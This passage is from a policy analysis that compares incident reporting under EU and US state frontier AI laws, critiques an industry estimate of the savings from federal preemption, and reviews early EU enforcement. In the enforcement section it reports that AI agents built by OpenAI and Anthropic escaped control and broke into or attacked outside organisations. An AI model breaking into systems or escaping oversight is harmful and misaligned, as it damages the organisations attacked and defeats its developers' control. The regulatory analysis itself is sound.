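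On that date the developer has to report to both the EU's AI Office and California. SB 53 has no exception for incidents abroad. The last column shows what would happen if the developer learned of the same death a month later, on Monday 4 January 2027.

| Who must receive the report | Main content | Deadline if learned on 4 December 2026 | Deadline if learned on 4 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
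| AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Chain of events and the company's response, with a root cause analysis | 14 December | 14 January |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use | 19 December | 19 January |
| New York Department of Financial Services | The same four items | No duty yet | 7 January |
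| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | The first three items, on a form that also covers internal use | No duty yet | 7 January |

If the robots were still running and other workers were at risk, the state laws would also require disclosure to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. One call to the right authority would probably satisfy all of these laws.

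In January the developer can write one short statement and send it to all three states by Thursday morning. The two new laws add little writing, but they give the developer only three days, instead of California's 15, to establish what happened. California and Illinois let a developer amend its report as it learns more, which makes the short deadline easier to meet. The EU report takes more work, and the developer must file it whatever the states require.

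Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for lesser harm to health or for harm to rights, property or the environment. A developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline, because Article 55 of the Act only requires it to report "without undue delay".

A death is an easy case because it is reportable under all of these laws. If the model had instead broken into another company's servers and hurt nobody, the developer might have to report it to the AI Office within five days but not to any state, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. For such incidents, the legal work of deciding which laws apply could take longer than writing the reports.

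### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of fragmentation comes from CCIA, which, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

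About $39 billion of the total is cheaper procurement. Wagener expects the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services, such as consulting and accounting, over the decade. He takes a CCIA finding that AI tools make the workers who use them 15% more productive, and assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%:

$1.3 trillion × 15% × 20% = $39 billion

This calculation works only if 20% means 20 more users per hundred workers. If it means a 20% increase in the number of users, and half the workers already used AI, there would be ten more users per hundred and the saving would be $19.5 billion. He also assumes that contractors would pass the whole saving on to the government.

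The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5%, or about $660 billion, by 2035. The federal government usually collects 17.3% of GDP, so it would receive about $114 billion more in 2035 and $561 billion more over the decade.

Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, but Wagener treats it as the effect of preemption. His table compares GDP "with federal preemption" to a baseline without the forecast gain. He therefore assumes, in effect, that none of the gain will happen if state laws remain. This is hard to reconcile with his own procurement estimate, in which AI already makes workers 15% more productive without preemption.

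His two calculations also treat preemption differently. In one, he assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by contractors by 20%. If they raised the economic gain from AI by the same proportion, they would account for a sixth of the total gain, and the extra tax revenue would be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion. Even the lower figure depends on the 20%, for which he gives no evidence.

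Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he used Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four he considered. That choice makes the estimate cautious about AI's effect on the economy, but not about the effect of preemption. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The procurement saving was higher then, at $65 billion, because he assumed a productivity gain of 25%. The total later more than doubled because he switched to a different economic growth forecast, while his estimate of how much preemption would raise adoption stayed at 20%.

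#### Which laws the estimate covers

Citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, CCIA reported that 1,134 state AI bills had been introduced in 2025 and 131 had become law as of 10 July. These figures cover AI laws in general. The 131 do not include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which their governors signed after that date.

Wagener's argument is mostly about companies that use AI. He worries that a consulting firm might have to "certify one model for California and another for New York", or keep its staff in two states from using the same tool. The frontier laws require neither, because a consulting firm that buys access to a model has no duties under them. He also warns that private lawsuits could make a whole category of tools too risky to sell. Illinois and New York rule out private lawsuits under their frontier laws. In California, only the Attorney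 General can seek the civil penalty, although employees can sue over retaliation.

A second industry estimate has the same limitation. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes how the Chamber extrapolated the effects of Colorado's 2024 AI Act to the whole country. The Chamber drew on the methods of a study that projected Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the Act. But the Act was not a frontier law, and Colorado has since replaced it.

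These estimates may still be relevant to state AI laws as a whole, since AI adoption could well slow down if dozens of states wrote conflicting rules for hiring software. But the estimates are not evidence about SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, and preempting only those three laws would bring few of the savings that CCIA describes.

### Uniform rules and lighter rules

An estimate for frontier laws alone would also have to separate the savings from making the laws uniform from the savings from removing their requirements. If the strictest law costs a developer $10 million a year and the differences between laws add $1 million, replacing them all with one equally strict federal law would save only the $1 million cost of fragmentation. Preempting them without imposing any federal duties would save $11 million, but $10 million of that would come from dropping the safety work.

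The differences probably add little to the cost of the framework, which is usually the longest document. California and Illinois require it to cover the same ten topics, from capability thresholds to internal use. New York's list is the same, according to Gluck, except that developers must describe how they "handle" each topic instead of how they "approach" it. A developer can write one framework for all three states and add chapters for the EU's extra risks.

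Companies already seem to be working this way. CSIS reports that University of Oxford researchers compared several companies' published frameworks with the EU Code in 2025 and found a great deal of alignment. OpenAI says its governance framework explains how its practices align with the Code. Alignment in content suggests that a developer does not have to start again for each law, though it does not prove that a document satisfies every one.

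The states have also limited how much rules can vary within their borders. Illinois bars its cities from regulating frontier models, and California overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Small differences and legal risk

Companies can reply that two nearly identical definitions may be riskier than two plainly different ones, because it is easy to overlook the difference. The statutory texts support this:

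- **Research access.** Suppose a developer lends an unreleased model to a university that wants to study how it stores facts. In Illinois this does not count as deployment, because the main purpose is research. California exempts only development and evaluation, so the developer may first have to publish a transparency report there.
- **Unfinished training.** California covers a company that has started a training run and intends to pass 10^26 operations. Illinois's definition does not mention intent, so a company halfway through its first such run is arguably not yet covered.
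- **The start of the clock.** California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once it knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one occurred, which may be earlier.

Specialists can get such details wrong too. CSIS lists Illinois's deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but the law enacted by the Illinois General Assembly sets it at 72 hours. A company that relied on CSIS's figure could report 12 days late and face a fine of up to $1 million.

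Even identically worded provisions may come to be applied differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York department's rulemaking power as broad, and California's regulators need not follow its interpretation. Each legislature can also amend its own law. Complying with three similar statutes may be manageable, but complying with twenty that drift apart would be much harder.

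The risk is limited at present because none of the three state laws appears to forbid something that another requires, so a developer can follow the strictest reading everywhere. It would then publish some reports earlier than necessary and report a few incidents that did not legally qualify. This is a modest expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers have fewer lawyers, but they also have fewer duties and, in California and Illinois, face no civil penalty for missing reports.

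Legislators could reduce the duplication without giving up their own laws. California and Illinois already let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that the state recognises as equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. Neither state accepts a report made to another state or to the AI Office. If both states and New York accepted a report to the AI Office, the developer in the January example could file one report instead of four, within 72 hours.

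### What data would settle the cost question

Because the New York and Illinois laws start on the same day, large developers could compare what they spend on frontier compliance in 2026, when they have only California and the EU to satisfy, with what they spend in 2027. They would have to separate spending on safety work they would do anyway, work that at least one law requires, and extra work needed only because the laws differ. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028, and what developers pay for them will be the cost of a stricter duty rather than a merely different one.

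Companies that want preemption have a reason to overstate the extra work, so someone independent should check their records. Legal fees, staff hours and the number of separate filings are fairly easy to verify. So are delays, such as a model reaching customers in Illinois later than in Texas. New York and Illinois will also have to calculate their own running costs so they can divide them among developers, which should yield some of the first official figures.

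CCIA's broader claim needs different evidence, because it concerns the firms that use AI. Researchers could track how quickly similar businesses on either side of a state border adopt AI, before and after one state's law on its use takes effect. Simply comparing states with and without such laws would be misleading, since California has both many AI laws and many technology companies. If adoption slowed only on the side with the new law, economists could use the size of the slowdown in place of CCIA's assumed 20%.

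## What compliance and enforcement have shown so far

A frontier AI law is worthwhile only if it changes how companies behave, and there has been little time to find out whether these laws do. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

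The limited evidence so far is easy to misread. A published safety framework describes a company's safeguards but doesn't prove that the company follows them. By early December 2026 the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies under the AI Act, but it had not announced formal proceedings against any of them or found a violation. Being questioned does not mean that a company has been accused of anything.

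### Who signed the Code of Practice

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's voluntary Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying it "supports AI safety" (The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). It therefore has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

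Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed it either, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act binds all four companies if they sell models in the EU, but the AI Office cannot check them against the Code's commitments.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of the Code's reach. The safety chapter applies to providers in the upper tier, so a small developer that signs the whole Code takes on few commitments beyond those on transparency and copyright. The European Commission says "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed and are implementing the Code. Outsiders can't check this because the Commission does not appear to have published its list of models with systemic risk.

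At the end of July 2026, just before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The timing suggests that the company had the deadline in mind, but an account of existing practices does not show that the company changed any of them.

### The powers that began in August 2026

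For the first year, the AI Office relied on informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, to ask signatories and other providers about their practices. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes this period as very cooperative. The Office still prefers such talks, but the Commission has also had formal powers since 2 August 2026.

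| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself and obtain access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Require a provider to correct a failure or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

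The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A provider can be fined without breaking a safety duty. According to Mondaq, the same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation.

The Office has also opened three channels for receiving information, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One is for complaints about AI systems that the Office supervises, another is for whistleblowers who work with a provider, and the third is for downstream providers. Through the third, a software firm can complain that it cannot get the documentation it needs from a model's developer, and the Office can then send the developer a formal request.

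### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because two news reports had described the requests by 26 August. In one, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The other, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September (Boursorama, *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

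The requests went to two groups. Those sent to the first group, some developers of the most advanced models, concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. She added that some providers had not received a request because the Office had already been in close contact with them.

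The second group had failed to publish the required summary of training data or to answer informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published summaries with little detail or none at all. Some may have had a lawful reason, since providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Reports differ on how many companies were in each group. Euractiv puts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, while the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave that figure for both subjects combined. He declined to name the companies because, he said, these were "simple requests for information" (TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). Withholding the names protects companies that may have done nothing wrong, but it also means customers cannot tell which developers have yet to account for their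 training data.

Euractiv reports that if a company ignores such a request, the Commission would send a second one, and the company would risk a fine only if it ignored that too.

### Questions about escaped agents

In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about breaches by their AI systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

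The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen described the questions to reporters in Lisbon (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

When asked, Virkkunen said the companies had reported their incidents to the AI Office. This partly answers Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a blog post. But she also said that the Commission had heard of some incidents through the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Companies cannot report what they do not know, so the Office would have to check whether developers monitor their agents well enough to notice an escape.

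Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would start an investigation and would not establish that either company broke the law.

#### What the Commission would have to prove

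Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. It would then have to show that the company should have foreseen that its agents might escape and did too little to prevent it, but not that the escape itself was a reportable incident.

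The argument still depends on whether the Act covers the model. It is therefore stronger for OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, if Sol was already on the EU market, than for the unreleased research model that was mainly responsible.

The companies could also object to the timing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied, so the Commission could plausibly find a violation. But a court might not let it impose a fine for conduct that had ended by August. A fine would be easier to defend if the failure continued after 2 August, or if a company gave misleading answers to the requests.

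Enforcement also faces a political obstacle. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg notes that the probes could increase tensions. Even so, in July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The size of the evaluation staff

Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. Epoch AI's list had at least 33 models above the EU threshold by mid-2025, or about one per staff member. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 by the end of 2026, which would be about two per staff member if the unit stayed the same size.

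The Act makes developers do most of the testing, so the unit does not have to test every model. But someone has to read the developers' reports closely enough to notice what is missing. Pour Demain, a policy group, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). That figure seems to cover more than evaluation, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

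The Commission is trying to rely less on what developers report. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing. It also invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk (European Commission's *Call for participants*).

The number of staff needed depends partly on the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 operations would cut the forecast for the end of 2026 from 77 models to 24, so the same 36 people could spend about three times as long on each. The Commission could get much of that benefit by concentrating on the leading developers instead, and its safety requests in August suggest it is already doing so.

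### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 produces some documents that anyone can read and others that only officials see.

| Document or action under SB 53 | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework of a large frontier developer | The public |
| Transparency report on a new frontier model | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
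| Lawsuit by the Attorney General for a civil penalty | The public, once filed |

The statute exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce a similar report on employees' disclosures. These reports will provide the first regular official figures.

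Until then, outsiders can judge compliance mainly by comparing a company's framework with its conduct. How well this works depends on how specific the framework is. Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every model at least two weeks before release, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If both release a model after a weekend of internal tests, the first has broken its framework, but the Attorney General would struggle to prove that the second has. A developer therefore takes a smaller legal risk by promising less, which is the opposite of what legislators wanted.

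SB 53 also lets a developer change the promises in its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. Even if the pledge had been part of a framework under SB 53, Anthropic could have removed it this way without breaking the law.

Virkkunen told reporters in November that several US states were also investigating the escaped agents. ECO does not report which states she meant or which laws they were using. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cannot be the basis for such a case because neither takes effect until 1 January 2027. Among the state frontier laws, that leaves only SB 53, although an attorney general could also use general consumer protection law.

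### Whether developers have changed their conduct

Sixteen AI companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before the EU had its Code or California had SB 53, and four more joined them later. The leading developers would probably have frameworks in 2026 without any law, so the frameworks' existence is almost no evidence that regulation has had an effect. Better evidence would come from duties that companies had not already accepted, especially ones they would rather avoid.

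The EU's training data summaries are the best example so far. Developers have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose their data, and a year after the duty began, many had published little or nothing, so a legal duty without enforcement was evidently not enough to persuade them. If most of the companies that received requests now publish proper summaries, the requests will be the most likely cause. California's AB 2013 also requires training data summaries, but a company has little reason to fill in the Commission's form except to satisfy the Commission.

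Incident reporting is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the AI Office that SB 53 may not have required them to report to California, so the European rules seem to have brought officials more information. But both companies also disclosed incidents publicly, and they might have told the Commission even without the rules. Neither law prevented the escapes, although SB 53 was in force in July and the EU's duties already applied, but without penalties.

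The same companies have also faced other pressures. CNA reports that the signatories of the White House Accord agreed in December to announce internal controls by the end of the year, partly so that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Their customers and insurers presumably want the same thing. If fewer agents escape in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether the Commission or the White House deserved the credit.

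The EU has used its formal powers more visibly than the states, but the breadth of its rules explains only part of this. Its broader rules did matter for the copyright requests, since many of the companies that received them have probably never trained a model near 10^25 operations and no US frontier law would cover them. The safety questions went to developers of the most advanced models, and a threshold of 10^26 might have covered most of those companies too. With these developers, the Commission's advantage is its power to demand documents, inspect models and impose fines large enough to matter to a large company. California could give a state office similar powers over large frontier developers without extending its law to more models.
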